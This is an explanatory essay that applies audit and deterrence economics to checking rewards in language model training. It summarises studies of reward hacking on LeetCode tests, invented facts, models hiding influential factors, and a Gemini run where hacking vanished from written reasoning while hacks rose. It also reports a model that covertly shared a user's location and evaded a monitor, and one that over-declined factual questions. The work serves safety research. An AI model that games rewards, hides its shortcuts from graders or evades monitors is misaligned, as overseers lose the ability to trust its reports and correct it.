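In Gujarat's old system, p was close to 1 on paper, because the rules required an audit of every eligible plant each year. But 44.3% of the repeat measurements were above the limit, compared with only 15.5% of the auditors' readings. Even if all the auditors' above-limit readings were correct, they had disclosed at most 35% of the violations. In the new system, the figures were 38.5% and 33.1%, so auditors could have disclosed up to 86%. With p equal to 1, the penalty F needed to make hiding a violation unprofitable would be at least 1.9 in the old system and 0.16 in the new one.

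More audits under the old incentives would have done little, because a plant could have bought another favourable report. The government inspectors didn't depend on plants for work, but they often made their extra visits to plants where an accurate reading would have had few consequences. More checks help only to the extent that they are likely to uncover the truth and the truth is likely to have an effect.

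The experiments don't directly compare changing incentives with adding checks. The audit reform did both, since it included rechecks of a fifth of the readings, and the researchers didn't compare what each approach achieved for the same money. Still, random checks seem to have worked better on auditors than on plants, and the pay scheme may explain why. An auditor's accuracy on the rechecked readings set the fee for every audit, while an extra inspection affected only the plant inspected. For an auditor with ten plants, the difference between the lowest and highest rates was 175,000 rupees. The researchers also kept the recheck rate fixed, which avoids the problem of auditors who stop checking once violations become rare.

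In language model training, the developer, not the model, chooses the verifier. A developer who compares verifiers by how quickly the model's scores rise may end up keeping the most lenient one, much as the plants did with their auditors. Rechecking a random sample of the verifier's scores against ground truth could expose the leniency, as long as the people or models doing the rechecking don't also benefit from high scores.

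## Audits during reinforcement learning: how often, how severe, and of what

In several 2026 experiments, researchers audited the rewards given to language models during training. They checked some of the rewards against a better standard and penalized answers that failed, varying how often they checked, how large the penalty was and which answers they chose. Only one experiment audited a reward that the model generated itself, by majority vote. The others audited a separate reward model or a set of weak tests. The break-even formula applies to all of them, but a model's votes and self-grades change with its weights, while a separate reward model or test stays the same throughout training.

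### What a training record can't reveal

Audits are necessary because the data that training produces can't show whether a verifier is making mistakes. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove this for verifiers that only accept or reject answers. An accepted answer earns the same reward whether it is right or wrong, so the weight update and the model's later answers are the same too. A monitor that reads only the data from training therefore can't tell whether all the accepted answers are right or many are wrong. For the same reason, no correction based on that data alone can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also risking correct answers.

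The proof allows any division of the accepted answers into right and wrong. Someone who knows mathematics could read the answers and rule out many of these divisions, but that knowledge comes from outside the record and works like an audit.

Moya and colleagues also tested how well partial audits work. They trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint in which those two were right and the earlier ones wrong. After ordinary training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to new prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The researchers then audited each accepted answer with 25% probability and added a correction to the training update to make the errors they found less likely. This raised accuracy to 95.2%, compared with 97.2% when they audited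 every accepted answer.

Auditing a quarter was probably enough because the task led mainly to one error, copying the hint, so making the audited copies less likely also made the unaudited ones less likely. The mathematical guarantee for this method assumes that audits cover every accepted error the model might make. Partial audits can still work if the audited errors resemble the rest, but an error that the audits never sample could keep becoming more common.

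### Frequent small fines and rare large ones

Becker's theory implies that a rare, severe penalty can deter a risk-neutral offender as well as a frequent, mild one. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a Qwen3 policy with 1.7 billion parameters. The policy's reward came from a separate reward model built on the same base model. The researchers used the average score from two larger reward models as ground truth and called it the gold reward. They put both rewards on a common scale and defined "rent" as an answer's ordinary reward minus its gold reward.

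Without audits, rent made up 41% of the increase in reward over 600 training steps. Some of that rent came from invented facts. When the researchers asked about nonexistent studies, laws and companies, the trained policy made up details 97% of the time, compared with 83% before training. Its reward model gave higher scores to confident, specific answers but couldn't check them. A reward model built on Llama instead gave higher scores to displays of diligence. The Qwen policy trained on that reward invented details only 17% of the time, but it left 67% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look up the answer instead.

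In the audit experiment, an audited answer received its gold reward, minus F times any rent above a tolerance. The tolerance was set so that 90% of the starting policy's answers had rent below it. The researchers varied the audit rate p and the penalty F while keeping the expected fine, p × F, at 1. Because audits put gold rewards into training, the researchers instead judged the results by the share of 300 prompts on which two outside models preferred the trained policy's answer to the starting policy's.

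| Condition | Audit rate | Penalty F | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No audits | 0% | None | 66.6% |
| Rare, severe fines | 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| Intermediate | 5% | 20 | 70.9% |
| Frequent, mild fines | 20% | 5 | 71.4% |
| Audits without fines | 5% | 0 | 68.0% |
| Gold reward for every answer | 100% | 0 | 75.7% |

On average, the win rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the audit rate, with a 95% range of 1.6 to 6.5. Nearly all of the improvement came as the audit rate rose from 2% to 5%. Going from 5% to 20% took four times as many audits and added only half a percentage point. Rare, severe fines cut rent from 41% to 20% of the reward gain, but the answers were hardly better than with no audits.

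Wang, Du and colleagues attribute part of this result to noise. Each update used 512 answers, so a 2% rate meant about ten audits. At the start of training, only about one of them would have found enough rent to incur a fine. Their training method doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so it lacks GRPO's limit on how negative an advantage can get. The lowest advantage was -28.7 at the 2% rate, compared with -7.5 at 20% and -1.3 without audits. Advantages within a group add up to zero, so when one answer out of eight gets -28.7, the other seven average +4.1. They get this boost even if they contain just as much rent but weren't audited.

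GRPO's limit would prevent these extremes, but it would also weaken the penalty, as the earlier calculation showed. A rare, severe penalty therefore works badly with either method.

The comparison also favored frequent audits for a reason unrelated to noise. Each audit takes back the rent as well as imposing a fine, so more frequent audits discourage extra rent more strongly even when pF is fixed at 1. By the break-even formula, each extra unit of rent above the tolerance changes the expected reward by 1 - p - pF, which here equals -p. This is -0.02 at the lowest audit rate and -0.20 at the highest. All three conditions were just past the break-even point, but the most frequent audits discouraged extra rent ten times as strongly on average as the least frequent. To match them at a 2% rate, F would have to be 59 instead of 50.

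At a 5% audit rate, replacing the reward with the gold reward without a fine raised the win rate by 1.4 points, while adding the fine raised it by 4.3. Fines therefore accounted for most of the gain at that rate. The researchers didn't test audits without fines at 20%, where the replaced rewards would have mattered more, and they ran the full comparison at only one expected fine. The evidence favours frequent checks, but it doesn't show that their advantage would be as large if the total deterrent were equal.

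### Checking where two judges disagree

Wang, Du and colleagues also tried choosing which answers to audit. They checked an answer whenever the Qwen reward model scored it higher than the Llama one by more than a fixed amount. That threshold would have selected 5% of the starting policy's answers. As training went on, the two models' scores diverged more often and the audit rate rose to 8.2%.

These targeted audits gave a win rate of 73.1%, the highest for any form of partial auditing. But they were no more efficient than random checks at 5%. The win rate rose by 0.26 percentage points per thousand targeted audits and 0.28 per thousand random ones. The difference in win rate between the two methods was also small enough to be due to chance.

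A fixed threshold could also teach a policy to avoid audits. Training may make answers just below the threshold more common, because they keep their full reward while those just above it risk a fine. This could happen even if the model has no information about the rule. Economists look for a similar pattern, called bunching, in tax data, where unusually many taxpayers may report incomes just below the point at which a higher rate begins. They measure it by comparing the number of people just below that point with the number a smooth curve would predict.

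With targeted audits, 3.7% more answers than predicted fell just below the threshold, compared with 0.1% more under random audits. The 95% range for this difference is -0.2 to 7.6 percentage points, so there may have been no bunching. The rising audit rate shows that the policy didn't learn to avoid audits on a large scale.

The second reward model was more useful for choosing audits than for setting rewards. When the researchers ran no audits and instead rewarded each answer with the lower of the two models' scores, the win rate fell to 61.4%, lower than with the Qwen reward model alone.

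### Does a related judge give the policy more to exploit?

The policy and the reward model in the audit experiment came from the same family. Their shared training might have made the reward easier to exploit, because the reward model might miss the same faults as the policy, or harder to exploit, because it might interpret the policy's answers better. To test this, Wang, Du and colleagues compared pairings of policies and reward models based on Qwen, Llama and OLMo.

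Reward models scored answers from their own model family about 0.1 standard deviations higher than the gold reward justified. This bias was present before any optimization and did not detectably make the reward easier to exploit. When policies had moved equally far from their starting points, the share of the reward gain that came from exploiting the reward differed by only 0.2 percentage points between pairs of reward model and policy from the same family and pairs from different families. The 95% range was about -10 to +10 points, so a moderate effect in either direction remains possible. The bias itself does little damage during training, because it cancels out when training compares the policy's answers with each other.

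The amount of data used to train the reward model mattered much more. The researchers had policies write 64 answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Rent made up 42% of the resulting gain when the reward models were trained on 5,000 comparisons, but 17% when they were trained on 80,000.

These results may not apply to a model that grades itself. All the reward models learned from the same comparisons, which included equal numbers of answers from each model family, and they stayed fixed while the policy trained. A self-grading model uses the same weights to answer and to grade, so its answerer and grader have much more in common than two models from the same family.

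### Which test passes are worth checking

Weak tests raise a similar problem to weak reward models, because a program can pass them without doing its job. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters on LeetCode programming problems. The testing program had a flaw that let an answer supply its own version of the testing function. An answer counted as a hack if it passed this way but failed the problem's real tests. Training ran for 40 steps, starting from a version of the model that produced hacks 24% of the time. The reward was 3.5 for a pass and 0.5 for an ordinary failure.

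If a caught hack gets the same reward as a failure, an audit can stop a group of answers from reinforcing hacking without discouraging it. Suppose a group contains 16 answers, of which four are hacks and twelve are failures. If the audit catches all four hacks, every answer gets a reward of 0.5 and every advantage is zero.

Li and colleagues instead gave a caught hack a reward of -2.5, which is as far below the reward for failure as the reward for a pass is above it. If a pass gets *a* and a failure gets *b*, a caught hack gets 2*b* - *a*. In a group where every pass is a hack, this exactly reverses every advantage.

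The correction has the largest effect on groups with few passes. When k of the K answers in a group pass, each passing answer has an advantage of

√[(K - 1)(K - k)/(Kk)].

The table shows this for 16 answers when all the passes are hacks and an audit catches every one.

| Hacks in the group | Advantage of each hack without an audit | If a caught hack earns 0.5 | If a caught hack earns -2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
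| 1 | +3.75 | 0 | -3.75 |
| 4 | +1.68 | 0 | -1.68 |
| 8 | +0.97 | 0 | -0.97 |
| 12 | +0.56 | 0 | -0.56 |

Checking a hack in the first group changes its advantage by 7.5, compared with only 1.1 in the last group. The researchers therefore audited whole groups, starting with those that had the fewest passes, until they had checked about a third of all passing answers.

With the -2.5 correction, targeted audits nearly eliminated hacking within about ten steps in all three runs. Auditing groups in random order, with the same correction and budget, left hacks at 36% to 52% of answers over the last ten steps, compared with 53% without audits. Checking single passing answers at random left 46% to 56%. Targeting also needed about half as many checks, because the budget was a share of all passing answers and there were fewer of those once hacking had nearly stopped. On new problems, models trained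 with targeted audits hacked at most 0.3% of the time, while those trained with random group audits hacked about half the time.

Targeted audits did no better than random ones when a caught hack earned the same reward as a failure. In a separate comparison, Li and colleagues audited eight groups per step. The hack rate was 46% when they chose the groups with the fewest passes and 42% when they chose groups at random. Even checking every passing answer didn't reliably work with this correction: the hack rate in the last ten steps was 21% in one run, 8% in another and 1% in the third. With the -2.5 correction, checking every passing answer eliminated hacking.

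The break-even formula explains why random audits failed at this budget. A reward of -2.5 removes the 3 points gained by hacking and subtracts another 3, so F is 1 and honesty breaks even only at an audit rate of 50%. At 33%, a hack still earned about 1.5 on average, three times as much as an honest failure. Targeted audits could succeed with the same budget because they focused on cases where an uncaught hack would have been reinforced most strongly.

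### Buying true answers for a fifth of the questions

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, audited a reward the model produced itself. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on 17,398 mathematics problems, using the majority of eight sampled answers as the label. Accuracy improved and then collapsed, as in the earlier voting experiments. When they ignored every question whose majority answer was wrong, training stayed stable, so the wrong labels were the main cause of the collapse.

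They then supplied the true answer for 20% of the questions and kept the vote for the rest. To decide which wrong labels mattered most, they compared the advantages that the true label and the voted label would give to the same eight answers. They call the distance between these two lists of advantages the "corrective advantage gap". If A and Ã are the two lists, the gap is

√[(A₁ - Ã₁)² + … + (A₈ - Ã₈)²].

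Suppose three of the eight answers share the same mistake, two are correct and the other three are scattered. Voting gives each copy of the shared mistake an advantage of +1.29 and each correct answer -0.77. The true label would give each copy of the mistake -0.58 and each correct answer +1.73, and the gap is 4.8. If none of the eight answers is correct, the true label gives them all an advantage of zero. The gap is then only 2.8, because the label stops the mistake from being reinforced but there is no correct answer to reinforce instead. The gap is therefore larger for questions that the model sometimes gets right but usually gets wrong in the same way.

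In a first comparison, the researchers limited every selection method to questions with wrong votes, so each purchased label corrected an error. Training still collapsed when they chose questions at random, by how much the answers disagreed, or by how improbable the model's answers were. Choosing the questions with the largest gaps substantially reduced the collapse, but nobody could use this method in practice because calculating the gap requires the true answer.

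Their practical method, CARE, predicts the gap before requesting a label. Its two small classifiers use the model's internal activations, the lengths of its answers and how its votes split. For the two larger models, CARE kept the vote for the 25% of questions where it looked most reliable. Of the rest, it requested labels for those with the largest predicted gaps (20% of all questions) and discarded the other 55%. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks for the best checkpoint from each run.

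| Labels used in training | 1.7B model | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes only | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| Votes, plus 20% true labels chosen at random | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| Votes, plus 20% true labels with the largest gaps | 22.8% | 35.0% | 39.5% |
| CARE | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| True labels only | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

Random labels gave almost no benefit over voting alone. CARE came within about one percentage point of training on all the true labels for the smallest and largest models, though the difference was four points for the middle one. These figures come from the best checkpoints, so they don't show how far accuracy fell afterwards.

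CARE outperformed even selection by the true gap, which had more information but kept every remaining vote, right or wrong, so CARE's advantage doesn't come only from choosing better labels. Randomly chosen labels also worked better when the researchers discarded all the votes and trained only on those labels. An audit that corrects a fifth of the labels may not prevent collapse if training continues to reinforce mistakes in the other four fifths.

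### Why targeting mattered more in some experiments

The experiments used very different penalties, which may explain why their results on random audits seem to conflict. In the experiment with fines for rent, all the random audits were just past the break-even point, where cheating stops being profitable on average. With the -2.5 correction on LeetCode, random audits were well short of it. The purchased labels imposed no penalty beyond taking away an undeserved reward, so F was zero and random checks would have had to cover every question to reach break-even. Targeting adds less when random audits are already past that point. When they aren't, a small audit budget can still work if it goes to the cases that most affect training.

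Another experiment by Li and colleagues supports this explanation. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Countdown-Code, a set of arithmetic puzzles in which a model can cheat by changing the target number. They checked a random 28% of passing answers and raised the penalty to compensate for the low rate. A caught hack earned -5.94, compared with 1.2 for a pass and 0.2 for a failure. That makes F about 6.1, so at an audit rate of 14%, hacking has the same expected reward as failing honestly. Hacking fell below 1% in all three runs.

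However, models trained with the larger penalty solved 6 to 12 percentage points fewer new puzzles than models trained with targeted audits at the same budget. Checking every answer gave accuracy within about two points of targeted audits, so the lower accuracy came from how the random audits sampled and scaled the corrections. When the researchers restored division by the standard deviation, which caps the penalty's effect, 19% of answers were still hacks. These results fit the experiment with fines for rent, where severe penalties at low audit rates also produced little improvement.

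The rule for choosing which cases to audit also matters. The number of passes in a group directly affects how strongly training reinforces a hack, and the corrective advantage gap measures the error in the update. Disagreement between two reward models is a less direct sign of a problem, because either could be wrong.

A good rule for targeting audits can stop working as the policy changes. In the LeetCode runs that gave caught hacks the same reward as failures, hacking spread until over 80% of hacks were in groups with at least 12 passes. The groups with the fewest passes then contained no more hacks than groups chosen at random. Targeting also failed when the budget covered 10% of passes, but worked at 20%. All these runs started when about a quarter of answers were hacks and lasted 40 steps, so they don't show whether the method could reverse hacking that was already dominant or prevent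 it from returning later.

Li and colleagues also assume that the stronger check is reliable. Their real test suites took few enough resources to run on everything, so they could measure hacking accurately. A more resource-intensive check, such as a human expert or a larger model, could make its own mistakes, and targeted audits would then train the policy towards whatever that check missed.

### When the auditor also learns from rewards

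In all these experiments, researchers set the audit rate or the rule for choosing cases. Agarwal and colleagues consider an auditor that learns from its own rewards, alongside the model it checks, the solver. In this setup, which economists call an inspection game, the solver gains something extra by misbehaving but risks a lower reward if an audit catches it. The auditor receives a reward for each bad answer it catches and a penalty for each audit.

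Suppose misbehaviour brings the solver an extra reward of 1, and passing an audit earns it 4 more than failing. Misbehaviour breaks even when the audit rate is 25%, because the expected loss is then 0.25 × 4 = 1. Suppose also that each audit subtracts 1 from the auditor's reward, each catch adds 10, and false alarms carry no further penalty. Auditing breaks even when 10% of answers are bad, because the expected reward is then 0.1 × 10 = 1. At equilibrium, where neither side can earn more by changing only its own behaviour, 90% of answers are honest and the auditor checks 25% of all answers.

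If the developer doubles the difference in the solver's rewards from 4 to 8, misbehaviour breaks even at an audit rate of 12.5%. The auditor's incentives haven't changed, so auditing still breaks even when 10% of answers are bad. Doubling the difference therefore halves the amount of auditing but leaves the share of honest answers at 90%. Because fewer answers are audited, the share that are bad and go unchecked rises from 7.5% to 8.75%.

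Honesty can't stay above 90% in this game, because audits would then cost more than they earned and the auditor would cut back. To make the solver more honest, the developer has to change the auditor's rewards. Raising the reward for a catch from 10 to 20, for example, would raise honesty to 95%. In general, the two equilibrium rates are

honesty = (C - A)/(C + W) and audit rate = T/S,

where C is the auditor's reward for a catch, A the cost of an audit and W the penalty for a false alarm. T is the solver's gain from misbehaving, and S is the difference between its rewards for passing and failing an audit.

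Models in training may not settle at this equilibrium, because each policy changes gradually and the best response for each model keeps shifting as the other changes. Agarwal and colleagues therefore added a controller that adjusts both models' rewards during training. In their experiment, one copy of a 7-billion-parameter coding model wrote programs or declined to answer, while another looked for a test that would expose a bug. The controller chose among eight sets of rewards based on how well each had worked on problems with known tests.

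The share of attempts that were wrong programs fell from 61.9% to 28.6% with adaptive rewards but stayed near 60% with fixed rewards. Part of this drop may reflect caution rather than better programming. On a separate benchmark, the solver trained with adaptive rewards gave fewer wrong programs than one trained with a fixed reward for correctness, but it declined more often and solved fewer problems. The researchers ran each method only once. They were testing whether adaptive rewards help, so the results don't confirm the equilibrium formula.

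The problem with harsher penalties disappears if the auditor cannot reduce its checks in response. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) analyses benefit claims checked by an auditor that announces its audit rates in advance and keeps to them. In this model, raising the penalty never makes the auditor worse off. Under certain assumptions, including that no single claim noticeably changes the overall pattern, an auditor that adjusts its rates after seeing the claims does no better than one with fixed rates.

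A developer can commit to an audit rate by writing it into the training program, even if another model does the checks. But the people in Das and colleagues' theory know the audit rates in advance, unlike a policy in training, so the theory leaves out the noise that large, infrequent penalties add to weight updates.

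## When admitting a fault brings a penalty

An auditor with a limited budget may start with companies that have already admitted problems. But if an audit can only count against them, this gives companies a reason to hide a leak rather than report it. Similarly, if a model's reward falls whenever it discloses a fault, training makes disclosure less likely, whether or not the fault itself becomes rarer.

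### Auditing the factors a model reports

*How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses this problem for models that explain their answers. The model answers a question, then scores each part of the input, or factor, from 0 to 1 for how much it influenced the answer. In a question about hiring, the factors might include the candidates' identity, punctuality and experience. A verifier tests a score by replacing the factor several times and counting how often the answer changes. If the answer changes half the time, the factor's influence is 0.5. Each replacement requires another call to the model, so the verifier can test only some factors.

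When the verifier audits a factor, the model loses the squared difference between its score and the measured influence. If the model claims a, the true influence is Δ and the verifier makes n replacements, the expected loss is

(a - Δ)² + Δ(1 - Δ)/n.

Honesty makes the first term zero. The second is sampling noise, which even an honest model can't avoid. For example, three replacements can never give a measured influence of exactly 0.5. If each factor's chance of being audited is fixed, the noise is the same whatever the model claims, so honesty minimizes the loss.

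Under a proportional audit rule, a factor's chance of being audited depends on its share of the total importance the model reports. A factor with a score of 0 is never audited, so a model that scores every factor 0 faces no audits. It loses no reward, while a model that reports honestly loses a little to noise. A model that maximizes its reward therefore reports that nothing influenced it.

A bonus for each reported factor that the verifier checks creates the opposite problem. If the bonus is B, a model gets more reward for claiming that a factor with no influence has an importance between 0 and √B than for admitting that it has none.

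Zhang and colleagues propose making audits independent of the report, or reserving part of the budget (the "floor") for independent audits and allocating the rest by claimed importance. The table applies their formulas to two factors with a true influence of 0.5 each, three replacements per audit and a budget of one audit.

| Audit rule | Expected loss from honest scores | Expected loss from scoring both factors 0 |
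|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 0.083 | 0 |
| 10% floor | 0.083 | 0.033 |
| 30% floor | 0.083 | 0.100 |
| Independent of the report | 0.083 | 0.333 |

In this example, honesty beats silence only when the floor exceeds 25%. Using 12 replacements per audit reduces the noise, so a floor of 8% is enough. The noise is also lower when a factor almost always or almost never changes the answer, so the right floor depends on the task and how precise the audits are.

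The researchers calculated what a perfect reward maximizer would report on 4,000 records from four benchmarks. Under proportional audits, it scored 36.9% of all factors 0 even though they had some influence, and reported the other 63.1% truthfully. It had apparently hidden every factor that mattered, because when the researchers added a bonus, it inflated the importance of the same 63.1%, a distortion that applies only to factors with no influence. Audits independent of the report made all its scores truthful, and a 10% floor made about 98% truthful.

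Real models followed these incentives mainly when they were told the expected rewards. Zhang and colleagues described the audit rule to five Qwen and DeepSeek models and asked them to choose the report with the highest expected reward. When each option was listed with its expected reward, the models almost always chose silence under proportional audits and honesty under independent ones. Without those figures, the audit rule had much less effect. The study did not train the models, and training could still produce silence in a model that can't work out the rule.

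Some misleading reports already resemble the ones that proportional audits would miss. In one question, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had to choose who was good at mathematics after Helen did badly on the mathematics part of an engineering interview and John did well. It chose John and gave gender an importance of 0, although changing the genders changed its answer. A proportional audit would never have checked that score. The model may have been unable to identify what influenced its answer rather than hiding it, but finding the error requires an audit either way.

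### A penalty applied to written reasoning

Google produced a similar effect by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts, a form of reward hacking, also applied to the model's written reasoning. A grader that reads the reasoning can catch a shortcut more easily if the model mentions it, so the penalty falls more heavily on shortcuts the model discusses openly.

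Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives details of the run, which was small and did not contribute to any production model. During training, hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

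The 61% measures vocabulary, so the number of openly discussed hacks may have fallen by less. If hacks rose by 26%, as the features associated with them did, every 100 hacks at the start would have become 126 by the end. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Someone who judged the run by the language of its reasoning would have seen a large improvement even though the number of hacks had increased.

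In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This supports Google's conclusion that pressure on the reasoning caused the decline in mentions, although the evidence comes from one small run and a comparison. Dragan and Popa give the incident as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

### A smaller penalty for coming forward

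Removing every penalty for an admitted fault would encourage admissions, but it could also encourage the fault. In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, Kaplow and Shavell (1994) show how a legal system can encourage self-reporting without encouraging violations. A violator who reports pays the expected penalty for staying silent, or slightly less, and the authority doesn't investigate further.

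Suppose a regulator audits 10% of 1,000 companies and fines each violator it finds $10,000. A risk-neutral company expects a hidden violation to cost it $1,000. If the regulator charges $990 for a reported violation, reporting is cheaper than hiding, but breaking the rule costs almost as much as before. A company that would gain $2,000 from a violation still commits it, and one that would gain $500 still doesn't. If 300 companies violate the rule and all of them report it, the regulator needs to audit only 10% of the other 700, which means 70 audits instead of 100 with almost no loss of deterrence.

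Companies that dislike risk also benefit, because they pay a known amount instead of facing a small chance of a large fine. If audits miss 30% of violations, hiding one costs only $700 on average, so the charge for reporting it has to fall to about $700. Kaplow and Shavell show that inspection errors make self-reporting more valuable, because the regulator needs more audits to keep the same deterrence and so saves more by not auditing those who confess.

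When violations differ in severity, this approach audits people least when they admit the most. Let R be the highest charge for any admission, r the charge for the violation a company reports and S the largest total penalty the regulator can impose. The chance of an audit is then

(R - r)/(S - r).

The table gives an example with a maximum penalty of $10,000.

| Company's report | Charge | Chance of an audit |
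|---|---|---|
| No spill | $0 | 10% |
| Small spill | $400 | 6.25% |
| Large spill | $1,000 | 0% |

A company that had a large spill but admits only a small one pays $400 and has a 6.25% chance of paying another $9,600. Its expected cost is $1,000, so it saves nothing by understating the spill. A proportional rule would instead send the most auditors to the company that admitted the most. Kaplow and Shavell's pattern works because nobody gains by confessing to a spill that didn't happen. Models can also gain by overstating a factor's importance, so their high scores need checking as well.

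If the system works perfectly, every company that reports no violation is innocent. The regulator must still audit these companies, because otherwise a company could hide a violation without risk. An auditor rewarded only for catching violations, like the one in the inspection game described earlier, would soon stop auditing them because it would find none.

The same reasoning can set the reward for a model that admits a shortcut, much as DeepSeekMath-V2 received partial credit for admitting that a proof was worthless. Suppose an honest failure earns 0, an undetected shortcut earns 1 and a detected one earns -3. If audits catch 30% of hidden shortcuts, hiding one earns -0.2 on average. A reward of -0.1 for an admitted shortcut then makes admission better than hiding, and honest failure better than both. But if audits catch only 20%, hiding earns 0.2 on average. An admission must then earn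 more than 0.2 to be better than hiding, which also makes it better than honest failure. Leniency toward admissions preserves the deterrence that audits provide, but it can't make up for audits that catch less than the break-even rate, which is 25% in this example.

### Leniency for polluters in the United States

The US Environmental Protection Agency offers companies a similar bargain. According to Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Virtue or Else*, the agency's Audit Policy lets it reduce or waive certain penalties for companies that report their own violations and commit to continued self-regulation. These companies set up internal compliance procedures and promise not to repeat the violation.

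In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2011) studied whether companies that make such disclosures really police themselves. They found that regulators treated a disclosure as a sign of effective self-policing and moved enforcement resources away from the companies that came forward. Companies that disclosed violations and committed to self-policing also improved their compliance and environmental performance. They conclude that the lighter enforcement appeared justified.

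In a 2008 version of the study, Toffel and Short found that facilities committed to self-policing had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and that regulators scrutinized them less. They found strong evidence for both effects among facilities with clean records, but none among those with a history of compliance problems. A disclosure therefore seems more informative when it agrees with what regulators already know about a facility.

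These findings don't prove that leniency caused the improvement. Companies chose whether to disclose, and those already planning to improve may have been more willing to do so. Less scrutiny could also make compliance look better, since fewer inspections find fewer violations. The fall in toxic releases is harder to explain this way, unless facilities also became less likely to report them.

A company's disclosure of its violations may reliably help a regulator decide where to send inspectors, even if the company would have improved anyway. But disclosures could lose their value if companies learned to report minor violations to avoid inspections for serious ones. Kaplow and Shavell's bargain is narrower, since an admission settles only the violation reported and earns no trust about anything else. Short's research on facilities covered by the Clean Air Act also suggests that commitments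 to self-regulate need continued attention, as she found that monitoring companies worked better than warning them.

### Training a model to confess

Reducing the penalty for confessing has no effect on a model that never confesses, because training has no confessions to reinforce. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) avoided this problem by training GPT-4.1 on written examples of admissions. They used each of 385 school-level questions twice, once with a correct answer and once with a false one. After each answer, a user asked whether it was true, and the example ended with an honest reply. Because the researchers had prepared both answers, they knew which replies were honest and needed no audits during training. They also trained the model to give the false answers, so that it would have mistakes of its own to admit.

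The researchers then tested the model on much longer tasks in which it had a secret objective as well as its ordinary one. In one, it organized a day trip while secretly sharing the user's location with an outside email address. It had instructions to keep the secret objective confidential. They questioned the model after the task, and also after control runs with no secret objective.

Before the training, the model always denied having a secret objective. Afterwards, its admissions identified the runs with secret objectives with an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 is perfect. This score combines the share of secret objectives the model admitted with the share of its admissions that were true. The model falsely confessed in at most 1% of the control runs. Further questions recovered between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task, compared with none before training. Giving the model a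 harmless cover story made no difference to this result in three of the four tasks.

The trained model still carried out its secret objectives and evaded a monitoring model as often as before. Its honest answers therefore helped the researchers find the problem but did not reduce it. The test also used objectives written into the model's instructions. These are easier to report than a tendency acquired in training, which the model may be unable to describe. The researchers also did not penalize confessions. If a developer trained the model further and lowered its reward each time it confessed, it might stop confessing, just as mentions of hacking disappeared in Google's run.

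Two other methods also keep the confession separate from the reward for the work, so the model doesn't have to give up what it gained from the behaviour it reports. Casheekar and Tangirala (2026), in *Learning to Report Unsafe Tasks in a Multi-Agent Game*, describe confession training, which rewards an honest confession without changing the reward for the main answer. In self-incrimination training, a model calls a reporting tool whenever it acts on a hidden side task, but the action still goes ahead.

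### When a report stops the work

Reporting is harder to teach when it stops a task that would have earned a reward. Casheekar and Tangirala study teams of agents that share one reward for completed tasks. Any agent that witnesses an unsafe task can stop it by reporting, but the whole team then loses the reward. To encourage reporting, an auditor checks agents at random and fines those that stayed silent about unsafe work. Even if the fine is large enough to make reporting the best policy, the agents may not learn to report during training.

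Suppose four agents witness a task worth 1 to the team, and their expected fines for staying silent add up to 1.5. If all four stay silent, the team earns -0.5 on average, while reporting earns 0. Now suppose the agents share one policy and each starts to report 1% of the time, independently of the others. Any one report stops the task, so the chance of completing it falls by about 3.9 percentage points and the team loses 0.039. Expected fines fall by only 0.015. The average reward goes down, so training pushes the agents back towards silence.

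In this example, training moves towards reporting only if each agent already reports more than about 28% of the time. If the agents started out never reporting, the expected fines would have to exceed 4 in total to move training towards reporting, even though reporting becomes the best policy once they exceed 1.

If the agents have separate policies, a smaller total fine can be enough. An agent whose expected fine is 1.1 gains by reporting, no matter what the others do. Once it reports, the task no longer earns anything, so even small fines are enough to make the other three report. The same total of 1.5 can therefore work if the auditor first assigns enough of it to one agent. For a case with two witnesses, Casheekar and Tangirala also show that charging the fine only when an unsafe task goes ahead removes the obstacle without raising the total fine.

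They tested these predictions on small neural networks that had already learned to stay silent, in 24 different arrangements of agents and tasks. Putting witnesses of the same task in separate networks reduced the rate of completed unsafe tasks by 34 percentage points, compared with grouping the agents at random under the same audits. But only nine of 48 runs nearly eliminated unsafe tasks while completing at least 90% of the legitimate ones. No runs achieved this when all the agents shared one network and acted independently, but all 48 did when the agents shared a network and took the same randomly chosen action, because one agent could no longer cancel the reward by reporting while the others stayed silent and risked fines.

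In a further 24 arrangements, the researchers kept the budget and total deterrence fixed and changed only which agents they audited. One method chose agents in an order that let each group's reports make silence less rewarding for the next group. This reduced completed unsafe tasks by 42 points compared with audits chosen to make silence unprofitable for every possible group of agents. Even so, only 22 of 192 runs met both targets. The auditor in these experiments could always tell whether an agent had stayed silent about unsafe work, and a less reliable one would need more audits or larger fines.
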